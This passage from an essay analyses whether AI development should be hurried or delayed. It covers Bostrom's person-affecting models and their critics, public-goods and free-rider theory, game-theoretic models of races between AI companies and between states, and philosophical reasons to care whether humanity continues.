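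So if the parent came to care equally about all living people, she would have more reason to hurry, and prioritarian concern would give her still more. An altruist who cares only about people now alive could therefore support a launch that a comfortable egoist would oppose. This is awkward for the claim that humanity needs more impartial concern to survive, because the effect of that concern depends on whether it includes people not yet born, who lose little from a few years' delay.

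She also has safer ways to help the living. Many of the 62 million die of causes that existing cheap measures can prevent, such as malaria, so she can save some of them without putting anyone else at risk. But those measures cannot do much about ageing, so the argument for AI remains even after people have fully funded them.

The calculation also assumes that everyone shares the benefits. A commenter on LessWrong imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, while everyone would still bear the risk of extinction. An impartial person would need good evidence that treatments would reach people in poor countries before counting deaths there as a reason for speed.

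### What life-years leave out

Bostrom's models count only the length and quality of lives. In the discussion beneath *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people care about many other things, such as their children having happy lives, the world not ending, and perhaps living in a world they understand.

Bostrom accepted that people have such wishes. He replied that his section on love for relatives covers children, that AI could explain the world better to people who find it confusing, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has not written. The last reply is a significant concession, because if many people now alive want humanity to continue, an analysis of what is good for them should include that wish, unless it counts only their experiences.

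The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same complaint more bluntly in *Full speed ahead!* He thinks that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1%. He may well be right about her answer, but it does not show what is in her interest. She may refuse because she doubts that AI could give her such a long life, whereas Bostrom's models assume that it could.

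One reader tested how much a little concern for future generations would change the result. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk from launching AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, self-interested people do best to wait eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accepted a tenth less, about 1,000 years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Modest concern for the future would therefore make the launch much safer, at least if AI really offers such long lives.

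Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the moral view itself. He compared it to asking what someone should do if he did not want to die and was indifferent to killing others. He also argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might not have survived. The comparison is unfair because Bostrom counts the interests of everyone alive. The point about earlier generations is better, since people in 1800 also faced certain death, and few of us would want them to have risked our existence to avoid it.

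Bostrom answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile. Both are right about how governments behave, which suggests that a realistic policy would wait longer than Bostrom's models recommend.

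Häggström thinks that restricting the analysis to living people gives Bostrom an easy escape, because Bostrom can always tell critics that he was only working out what one view implies. He blames Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving the rest for later, and dreads its effect on policymakers. Bostrom does state the paper's limits, and says that it does not by itself support any particular policy. But his comparison with surgery has no such qualification, and a reader who remembers only the comparison could easily think he had shown more than he did.

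Another commenter used a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as a plan that kills 97% of people for certain and lets the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan monstrous, yet anyone who also cared about humanity's future should prefer it, since the survivors could rebuild. Jones admits that his own models have the same feature, and that many people's instinct to treat the two cases differently could lead to more caution. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the plan would also produce a very unequal result. These moral reasons would not matter to a purely selfish person who did not know whether she would be among the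 survivors.

The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. A commenter, cousin_it, argued that AI might obey a few powerful people who then dominated everyone else forever. Another replied that there would be no economic reason to keep human servants once machines did everything better, but people can be cruel without an economic reason. If a dominated life were as bad as a good outcome would be good, and lasted as long, launching would beat never launching only if the chance of success exceeded the chance of domination by about three percentage points. A selfish person who thought success and domination equally likely should therefore refuse to launch, even if there were no risk of extinction.

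### Who may consent

A patient who chooses a risky operation endangers only herself, but a company that launches superintelligence also endangers people who would rather wait. Häggström therefore insists on informed consent. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" is a reasonable requirement. He finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent.

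Bostrom had answered a similar objection from Kulveit, who complained that the analysis put a social planner in the patient's place. He said one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. He also expected the actual decision to come from a process that was neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thought it more useful to ask how people might influence it.

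The reply is reasonable, but the best delay depends on who decides. Bostrom adds up life-years, so the many deaths among the old weigh heavily in favour of speed. A vote would give each person an equal say, however soon they were likely to die. The median person is a little over 30, and their chance of dying this year is well below the 0.8% average. If safety research were making steady progress, a majority of purely selfish voters would probably choose a longer delay than the one that saves the most years of life.

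## Why a danger to everyone may move no one

Most of these calculations, including Jones's, estimate what people would choose if they all decided together. In practice, people decide separately, and each can leave others to pay for preventing extinction, because prevention protects everyone whether or not they contribute.

### Public goods

Economists call such a benefit a public good. Mancur Olson defined it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) as a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. National defence is the usual example, since an army protects tax evaders as well as taxpayers. The evaders free ride on it, much as most countries do on American asteroid defence.

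Olson argued that rational, selfish individuals in large groups will not pursue their common interests, although many social scientists had assumed that they would. In a group of ten, a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit she produces. In a group of a million she gets a millionth, as Olson later put it in the encyclopedia article *Collective action* (2008). She also gets her share of whatever the others produce, so if she is rational and selfish she leaves the work to them, even if everyone agrees that it is worth doing. Olson's best evidence is that no major modern state has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions, despite patriotism and people's need for law and order.

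He allowed for exceptions. Small groups can bargain, and an organisation can offer its members something that outsiders don't get, such as cheap insurance or the respect of friends. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reports that others called his argument the "zero contribution thesis", which is too strong as a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes her research on communities that look after shared natural resources without state control or private ownership. It also cites experiments in which people become less willing to contribute as the group grows, which suggests that cooperation among 8 billion people would be hard.

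Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls protection from existential risk a global public good that extends across generations. As Chevalier stressed, a country that pays for it gets only its own share of the benefit. Even a world government would capture only the part that goes to the living. On Bostrom's most cautious estimate, the Earth could support 10 million billion future lives, so the living are fewer than one in a million of those who stand to benefit. He thinks these future people would gladly pay us enormous sums to be more careful, but they have no way to pay us.

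On a person-affecting view, the conflict of interest between generations disappears. The living still have to cooperate with each other, but they can in principle do so. In this way extinction is an easier problem than climate change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rich old people who burn fuel leave most of the harm to the young and to the future poor, so they would not gain even if their whole generation cut back. A generation that risks its own extinction would gain by reducing that risk.

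### What $1,000 buys

Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $400 billion and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe would kill everyone and that each dollar buys an equal share of the reduction. An American who gives $1,000 then lowers the risk by 2.5 in a trillion. If she values her life at $10 million, this is worth one four-hundredth of a cent to her. To justify the gift on selfish grounds, she would have to value her life at $400 trillion, more than three times what the world produces in a year. If she has two children and values their lives as much as her own, the gift is still worth less than a hundredth of a cent to her.

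Across 330 million Americans, however, the same gift is worth $8,250, so it is worth making if she gives each compatriot about 12% of the weight she gives herself. Across 8 billion people, with the same dollar value placed on each life, it is worth $200,000, and a weight of 0.5% is enough.

These thresholds depend on how much safety the money buys, and the estimates differ greatly:

| Basis of the estimate | Cut in risk from $1,000 | Worth to the donor herself | How much each American must count | How much each living person must count |
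|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's package | 2.5 in a trillion | $0.000025 | 12% | 0.5% |
| Lifland's assumption about AI | 330 in a trillion | $0.0033 | 0.09% | 0.004% |
| Jones's curve, with a 10% risk | 1 in a trillion | $0.00001 | 30% | 1.25% |

The donor's own stake is less than a cent on every estimate, so someone who makes a real sacrifice for safety needs a motive besides self-interest. But she does not need to be impartial or to care about people not yet born. Even someone who cares two hundred times as much about herself as about a stranger can have good reason to give.

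Concern for compatriots is a stronger reason to spend money on reducing existential risk in a large country than in a small one. In the parent's country of 70 million, spending the $1,000 is worth $1,750 to the population, so she would have to value each compatriot at least 57% as much as herself for the spending to be worthwhile. In Denmark, with about 6 million people, it is worth only $150, so even a Dane who loved every other Dane as herself would also need to care a little about foreigners to justify spending the money.

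A gift can also be better than keeping the money but worse than another gift. On the package's figures, $1,000 prevents about 0.02 expected deaths worldwide, roughly a tenth as many as mosquito nets would, though on Lifland's figures for AI, safety is a better use of the money than nets.

### Small chances and single votes

The philosopher Derek Parfit's argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a reason to take even a chance of 2.5 in a trillion seriously. He thought it a mistake to ignore very small chances when they affect very many people or when people take them very many times. In his example, it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should think about the same chance of killing a million. If reactors had many parts that each carried such a risk every day, and engineers ignored those risks, there would soon be a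 catastrophe.

The example also shows how the $1,000 gift differs from the long shots in some of the earlier arguments. Gustafsson and Kosonen's selfish longtermism depends on an unlikely event with an enormous payoff. The donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe is tiny only because her gift is one of the 400 million needed to pay for the package. Together, the gifts would lower the probability of a catastrophe that many experts consider a real possibility by 0.1 percentage points.

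Voting has the same structure. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argue that a growing electorate removes a selfish person's reason to vote but not an altruist's. As the number of voters grows, the chance that one vote decides a reasonably close election falls roughly in proportion. The number of people who benefit from a better result rises at about the same rate, so for an altruist the two effects cancel out.

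Suppose that the better candidate would make every citizen $1,000 better off, that there are two citizens for each voter, and that a voter's chance of deciding the result is one divided by the number of voters. A vote is then worth $1 to the person who casts it in a town with 1,000 voters, but only a thousandth of a cent in a country with 100 million. Its expected value to all citizens is $2,000 in both places. If the voter cares about each of them 1% as much as she cares about herself, that is worth $20 to her, which may be enough to make her vote. When one side is far ahead, her vote is much less likely to decide the result, so both her self-interested and her altruistic reasons for voting are weaker.

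Olson denied that altruism would help. He compared an unselfish member of a large group to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail, whose effort makes no noticeable difference. Parfit replied with a case in which a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert. A thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a shared cart. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint more, which he may not be able to notice, yet it seems clear that everyone should pour. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore such effects, but found his arguments for this highly questionable.

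The case for reducing extinction risk doesn't depend on who is right about imperceptible benefits, because a donor to safety slightly raises the chance that everyone gets a very large benefit, rather than giving each person an imperceptible one. Parfit himself noted that one can plausibly deny that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit, but not that a very small chance is a chance.

### When everyone puts their own family first

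Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, each person's aims will be worse achieved than if no one had followed it. Self-interest is often self-defeating in this sense. The package would cost each American about $1,200 and, on the assumptions of the $1,000 example, give each of them safety worth $10,000. Each person does better by keeping the $1,200 whatever the others do, but if everyone keeps it, they all lose the safety.

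Caring about one's family instead of oneself doesn't help much. Parfit imagines two parents who cannot communicate. Each can save their own child from some harm, or save the other's child from a somewhat greater one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm. Two parents are rarely in this position, but millions often are, because each can spend on their own children whatever they save by not paying for a public good. Governments that put their own citizens first can likewise make all their citizens worse off.

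Impartial people cannot defeat their own aim in this way, because they all share it. But they can still fail to coordinate. If two of them settle on the second-best plan, neither can improve the outcome by switching alone.

Parfit does not conclude that selfish people are irrational, because the theory of self-interest is right about what is best for each person in these cases. But if self-interested people had to choose a code of conduct to teach in schools, they would choose some version of morality.

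He also suggests a change to ordinary morality that keeps most of its partiality. Under it, parents ought to contribute to a public good when enough others will do so that the contributors' children end up better off than if nobody had paid. In the $1,000 example, if each contributor pays $1,200, about 40 million Americans, or 12% of the population, would have to contribute. Even then, each parent would do slightly better for her own children by keeping the money, so she pays because she thinks she ought to do her share, not because she loves them.

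So people may need fairness rather than benevolence. Parfit lists trustworthiness, reluctance to free ride and sufficient concern for others among the motives that could solve such problems. Reluctance to free ride requires less of people than wide sympathy does, but it works only if they expect many others to contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people hate being "suckers", whose efforts others exploit, and may refuse to contribute for that reason alone. By contrast, a donor who cares a little about everyone has a reason to give even when few others do.

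### Taxes, laws and treaties

A selfish person who would never give $1,000 can still support a tax that takes $1,200 from every American. Because everyone else pays too, she gains about $8,800 on the example's assumptions. Thomas Hobbes argued similarly in 1651 that purely self-interested people have good reason to want a ruler strong enough to punish those who break the peace. Enforcing the tax also costs money, but far less than going without the public good.

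The reply is good and explains much of what governments do. Olson found the same pattern in American unions. More than 90% of workers stayed away from union meetings, yet more than 90% voted to make membership and dues compulsory. These choices were consistent, because attending a meeting takes an evening and changes almost nothing, while a compulsory rule brings in everyone's dues.

Once a selfish voter is in the polling booth, choosing the tax takes no extra effort, so even the smallest selfish reason is enough. Getting her there, or getting her to read about the tax beforehand, takes a stronger reason. Parfit cites an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. If an election with those odds decided the fate of the tax, her vote would be worth less than a hundredth of a cent to her and about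 $29,000 to Americans as a whole. If voting takes $20 worth of her time, giving every other American's interests 0.07% of the weight she gives her own would be enough to justify it.

Somebody also has to draft the law, explain it and persuade politicians to pass it. Olson saw that lobbying for a public good is itself a public good, and Parfit calls this a second-order dilemma. Suppose a $400 million campaign would raise the chance of the tax by ten percentage points. A $1,000 donation to the campaign would do nearly ninety times as much good as the same sum spent directly on safety, but it would be worth only about a fifth of a cent to the donor. Political action therefore requires much less concern for others than direct spending does, but it still requires some.

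The campaign would also face opponents. On Olson's theory, a few firms with a lot to lose organise more easily than millions of citizens who each gain a little, and a handful of large companies build the most advanced AI. Parfit is more hopeful about well-run democracies, where understanding the problem may be enough, because people can then vote for a solution or just tell pollsters they want one. He still thinks political solutions often need some people who will do their share without being paid. Once the law exists, it may last without them.

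No world government exists to impose the tax on countries, so a treaty has to rely on each country's consent and on whatever penalties the others are willing to apply. Small groups can bargain, so it helps that there are fewer than 200 countries and that only a few of them matter for some dangers. But rivalry among a few large powers creates other difficulties. Bostrom notes that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids for the whole world, while an agreement to give up a dangerous technology may fail if a single state breaks it.

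Even a treaty that every country kept would provide only as much safety as its signatories thought worthwhile. If they were purely self-interested, they would stop when more safety would no longer benefit people now alive enough to justify the sacrifice.

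## Races between companies and between states

Only a few companies and governments decide how fast the most advanced AI develops, so they can bargain in situations where a larger group could not. Their leaders would die in a catastrophe along with everyone they love. If fear for one's own life can restrain anyone, it should restrain them, whether or not they care about each other.

### A game for two companies

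Suppose two directors are building the same powerful AI, and each can take care or rush. The numbers below measure what a director's future is worth to her, including her life, her fortune and the satisfaction of winning. Death counts as zero.

| What they do | Worth of each future if everyone survives | Risk that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 110 each | None |
| One rushes | 130 for the one who rushes, 90 for the other | *r* |
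| Both rush | 110 each | 2*r* |

If her rival takes care, a director can have 110 for certain by doing the same. If she rushes instead, she gets 130 when everyone survives and nothing when they don't, which averages 130(1 − *r*). Rushing pays when:

130(1 − *r*) > 110, so *r* < 20/130, or about 15.4%

If her rival rushes, she compares 90(1 − *r*) for taking care with 110(1 − 2*r*) for rushing, and the threshold is the same. So a purely selfish director takes care when *r* is above 15.4%, even if she knows her rival will rush, and rushes when *r* is below 15.4%, even if her rival is careful.

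When *r* is below the threshold, each director does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush, though both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When *r* is 1%, the loss is small, since each future is worth 107.8 on average instead of 110. When *r* is 15%, there is a 30% chance that everyone dies, and each future is worth only 77 on average. Self-interest does the most damage just below the threshold, where the risk is high but not high enough to deter either director.

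Now let each director care about the other, and count the other's payoff at a fraction *w* of her own. Rushing becomes less attractive, because the 20 that she gains is 20 that her rival loses, and a catastrophe now costs her part of her rival's future as well. The threshold falls to:

20(1 − *w*) / (130 + 90*w*)

The risk below which the directors rush is 5.7% when *w*, the weight each gives the other relative to herself, is 0.5. It is zero when *w* is 1, so directors who cared about each other as much as themselves would never rush. Smaller risks require more concern. At a risk of 1%, each would have to give the other nearly 90% of the weight she gives herself, which few competitors do. An enforceable penalty of 20 for rushing would stop them at any level of risk, and two selfish directors would both vote for it.

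Concern for people outside the game works better, because they lose their lives in a catastrophe and gain nothing when a director wins. Suppose she has nineteen relatives and friends and values each of their lives at 100, about as much as her own. The threshold then falls to just under 1%, even if she cares nothing for her rival or for strangers. Yet Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more and have kept building AI. They may value winning far more than the example assumes, or believe that stopping alone would not make their families safer.

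### When the directors are wrong about the risk

If *r* is really 20% but both directors believe it is 10%, they rush, and there is a 40% chance that everyone dies. Their futures are then worth 66 on average, compared with 110 if both had been careful. If they had known the true risk, self-interest alone would have led them to be careful.

Concern for each other would also have saved them, since with *w* at 0.5 they hold back whenever they believe the risk is above 5.7%. Such concern acts as a safety margin for people who underestimate a danger, though a weight of 0.5 would not have stopped them if they had believed the risk was 1%.

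One director who underestimates the risk is enough to endanger both. Suppose one correctly believes that *r* is 20% and the other believes it is 5%. The second rushes. The first still does best to take care, which gives her 72 on average against 66 for rushing, but she has a 20% chance of dying because of the other director's mistake. With more companies, it becomes more likely that at least one director is too optimistic. People who think the danger is small are also more willing to run such a company.

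### When holding back depends on trust

In the game, each director who rushes adds to the danger. But if a single AI out of control could kill everyone, a second reckless project might add very little. If the risk is *r* whether one director rushes or both do, the threshold against a careful rival is still 15.4%. Against a rival who rushes, a director gets 110(1 − *r*) by rushing and 90(1 − *r*) by taking care, so she rushes however high the risk is.

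When the risk is above 15.4%, this version has two stable outcomes, one in which both take care and one in which both rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Both directors prefer the careful outcome, but each needs enough confidence that the other will choose it too. At a 20% risk, she should take care only if she is at least 73% sure that her rival will, and at a 50% risk she needs to be only 18% sure. Once her rival is rushing, caring about him won't lead her to take care unless she cares about him as much as herself.

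Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, has long argued that the AI race looks more like this than like a prisoner's dilemma. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022) starts from an ordinary arms race, in which each side can spend one unit on weapons and the side with more weapons takes ten units from the other. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then supposes that building might destroy everything, in which case both sides lose ten units. If the chance of destruction is 50%, a side that builds alone loses one unit on average, so each side should hold back if the other does. But if the other side builds, holding back loses ten units, while building loses six on average. With these payoffs, each side should build whatever the other does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, hold back whatever the other does if it is above 90%, and copy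 the other side in between. Grace made up the numbers to show that the best choice depends on them.

Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which half of each player's safety work benefits the other. In one example, AI that pursues the wrong goals has only a 7% chance of killing everyone, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. A player still does best to work only on safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning with less safe AI. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she adds that companies' haste is no evidence that haste is in their interest, so it is a poor reason for others to speed up.

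According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a mutual pause becomes stable when the risk of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is how bad doom would be, both compared with a world where nobody builds. In the directors' game *W* is 20 and *D* is 110, which gives 15.4% again. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. A commenter objected that winning might be worth much more to a leader who hoped that AI would let him live almost forever. The post's author thought that government leaders were not yet thinking this way but that company heads might be, which would raise the threshold for the people closest to the decision.

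### States that want to survive

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the trust dilemma to the United States and China. Calls for an American race to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they make a race a terrible idea. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres before the project is finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. An AI powerful enough to defeat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it didn't, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own democracy.

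So each state should prefer that nobody builds. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections would not have to be perfect. States often reject arms control when inspections would reveal too many other secrets, but Katzke and Futerman expect the largest data centres to be easy to spot from outside.

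They also give an example that counts against self-interest. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. A state that wants only to survive as a state should then build, since building carries a 10% risk and holding back a 20% risk. Someone who gives everyone equal weight would see it differently. If a Chinese project also had a 10% chance of escaping control, American restraint would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, but add an 18% chance of a world under Chinese domination. That would be dreadful for many people, but most of them would be alive. The physicist Arthur Compton took this view of the first atomic bomb, saying it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

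In this example, impartial concern can give a state a reason to stop when fear cannot, but it is needed because the states have no agreement. If each could verify that the other had stopped, the 20% would shrink and the selfish calculation would change.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. A catastrophe would kill both players whoever causes it, so when a rival is about to deploy AI anyway, the danger is the same whether a player deploys or waits. Only the prize affects the choice, and both rush to deploy. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss. Smaller disasters would not serve as a warning, because they leave the prize unchanged.

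The cancellation holds only if a player's own haste adds nothing to the risk. It disappears in the original game, where two reckless companies are twice as dangerous as one. Tan also assumes that the race is already under way, whereas Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider countries that have yet to choose. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of haste exceed the advantage of being first. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the rival can still be persuaded to stop. Tan proposes liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the winnings, neither of which requires anyone to become kinder. If the winner in the directors' game had to hand over 20, both would end up with 110 and neither would gain by rushing.

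### Enmity, secrecy and the number of racers

The best-known race model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, lets teams choose any level of precaution between none and complete. Each team has a random level of ability. Its score is its ability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's precautions are also the probability that its AI is safe. A number called enmity measures how much each team minds losing. At 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a team does not care who wins. If skipping all precautions is worth as much as the widest possible gap in ability, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

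| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Halving enmity always helps, but how much it helps varies widely. Enmity can fall because teams come to like each other or because the loser expects a share of the benefits, so the result does not show that anyone's motives have to change.

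In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safer when they don't know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close behind knows it has to cut corners. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that secrecy makes restraint harder. In its model, two firms can speed up or pause at any moment, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has run ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both race forever. When it is high, the leader stops to let safety catch up. In between, either pattern can last. But if firms can hide new systems for a while before releasing them, one can build up a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. The two results are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once and can't react to each other. Real companies watch each other for years, so openness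 probably helps them more than it hurts.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their profits, which a disaster would end. Restraint would be even easier if they also counted what everyone else would lose.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe must look before a state prefers a moratorium. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. By their formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest can sustain a mutual pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Once the ratio reaches about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, these thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so the results apply to caution more than to a complete halt. Roussel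 and colleagues also cite surveys and summits since 2023 as signs that governments take the danger more seriously, though voters' alarm is weak evidence of what a government would give up.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) imagines three companies racing from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses every human scientist. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three and served only their shareholders' joint commercial interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. Each company races because it ignores what its rivals would lose and hopes to win their customers.

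If one company alone adopts the slow pace, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point reduction is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, but it prevents more than 1.4 billion expected deaths. A director who counted everyone would therefore have an overwhelming reason to slow down alone, while one who cared only about winning would not. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, including the initial 75% risk, which comes from a scenario rather than measurement. If the initial risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

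Gan finds one way to slow the race without a rule. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would choose the slow pace out of self-interest. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some discoveries, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

### Montreal, Kyoto and asteroids

Governments have faced choices like these before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 tried to limit greenhouse gases. Both problems threaten the whole world, and Sunstein (2007) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that in both cases the present generation pays to prevent large losses to future generations. An impartial government would have wanted to deal with both problems, but the United States, which supported the ozone agreement early and strongly, has generally opposed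 binding limits on greenhouse gases.

Sunstein, a legal scholar, attributes the different US responses to ozone depletion and climate change to the costs and benefits Americans expected. Acting on ozone was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did. On climate, the expected benefits to Americans looked small relative to the costs, and he concludes that this balance would have to improve considerably before the country joined a climate treaty. Americans' concern for foreigners and descendants is unlikely to have changed enough between the two agreements to explain the difference.

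Britain is a stronger example. Orszag and Dinan's *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2011) notes that it was reluctant about ozone limits but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. It is hard to say which of the two countries was more generous. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw disputes Sunstein's account because he thinks that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable and that governments may act on climate for other reasons. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* also disputes it, arguing that national totals are a poor guide to policy. A measure that benefits a country as a whole can still fail if the losers are better organised, much as Olson would expect.

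Poorer countries had less reason than rich ones to join the ozone agreement. According to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), the gains were so large compared with the costs that rich countries could in effect pay poorer ones not to start making ozone-depleting chemicals. Substitutes for those chemicals kept the costs low. An AI company that slows its research has no equally good substitute for being first, though Gan points out that it could use the spare computing power to serve more customers.

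In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by whose effort they depend on. One capable country can deflect an asteroid for everyone, so self-interest may be enough, although Chevalier's figures suggest that even the United States buys less of this protection than it should. Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, because the disease can spread again from the last place it survives. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort, so each country has an incentive to leave the work to others. Some goods require restraint, such as not testing nuclear weapons.

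A single rich country could pay for AI safety research that everyone uses, and protecting its own citizens might justify the cost. Holding back from building a dangerous system is more like eradicating a disease, because one country or company that goes ahead can undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Self-interest can still produce restraint, but only if every capable state expects to gain from it or accepts payment to join.

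### Promises in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon supported the idea. Selfish directors in either version of the game would say the same, since they want everyone to slow down but will not do it alone. Critics suspected a different kind of self-interest and warned that government controls could mainly protect the leading companies.

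On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Even if every company spent a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from a twentieth, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the companies would also race harder. Audits could do more in a trust dilemma, where a director who can see that her rivals are careful has a selfish reason to be careful too. But the accord does not require companies to publish what the auditors find.

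The signatories think it may make sense to write these steps into law over time. Even then, each company would choose its own speed. Gan points out that a common limit on speed would raise questions under competition law. A company that secretly broke the limit would also still improve its chances of winning.

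## Reasons to care whether humanity continues

Fear of death, their own or other people's, might restrain the directors in the race. But nearly everyone now alive will die within about a century whether or not humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, thinks the key difference is that without extinction other people will live on after those now alive, and asks why that matters.

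Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, groups philosophers by how they judge human extinction. Those with equivalence views think extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves. Those with further-loss views think humanity's absence would be a loss as well. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no more people. Longtermists are the best-known holders of further-loss views, and they measure the loss in happy lives that never begin. But a person can believe extinction involves a further loss without giving unborn people equal weight, or any weight.

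### Attachment to a future one will not see

Suppose you will live a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, expects that most people would feel "profound dismay", although the disaster would not shorten their lives and they would never experience it. If he is right, people care about more than their own experiences. He also doubts that many would decide whether to welcome the asteroid by adding up the joy and suffering it would end.

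Some of the dismay comes from partial concern for the people you love, since any who outlived you would die violently a month later. Scheffler therefore adds a second case, in which all humans become infertile. This case resembles P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, according to the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike*. Nobody dies early in it, but Scheffler still predicts that people's lives would lose much of their meaning.

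Scheffler's explanation is that many activities depend on there being people later. The search for a cure for cancer may not succeed for generations, and a cure would be valuable because it would help large numbers of people over a long time. If humanity had thirty days left, even an immediate cure would do little good. Scheffler thinks the prospect of extinction undermines projects with either of these features, including much of science, political activism, building and environmental protection. He is less sure about art and scholarship, although they too need an audience.

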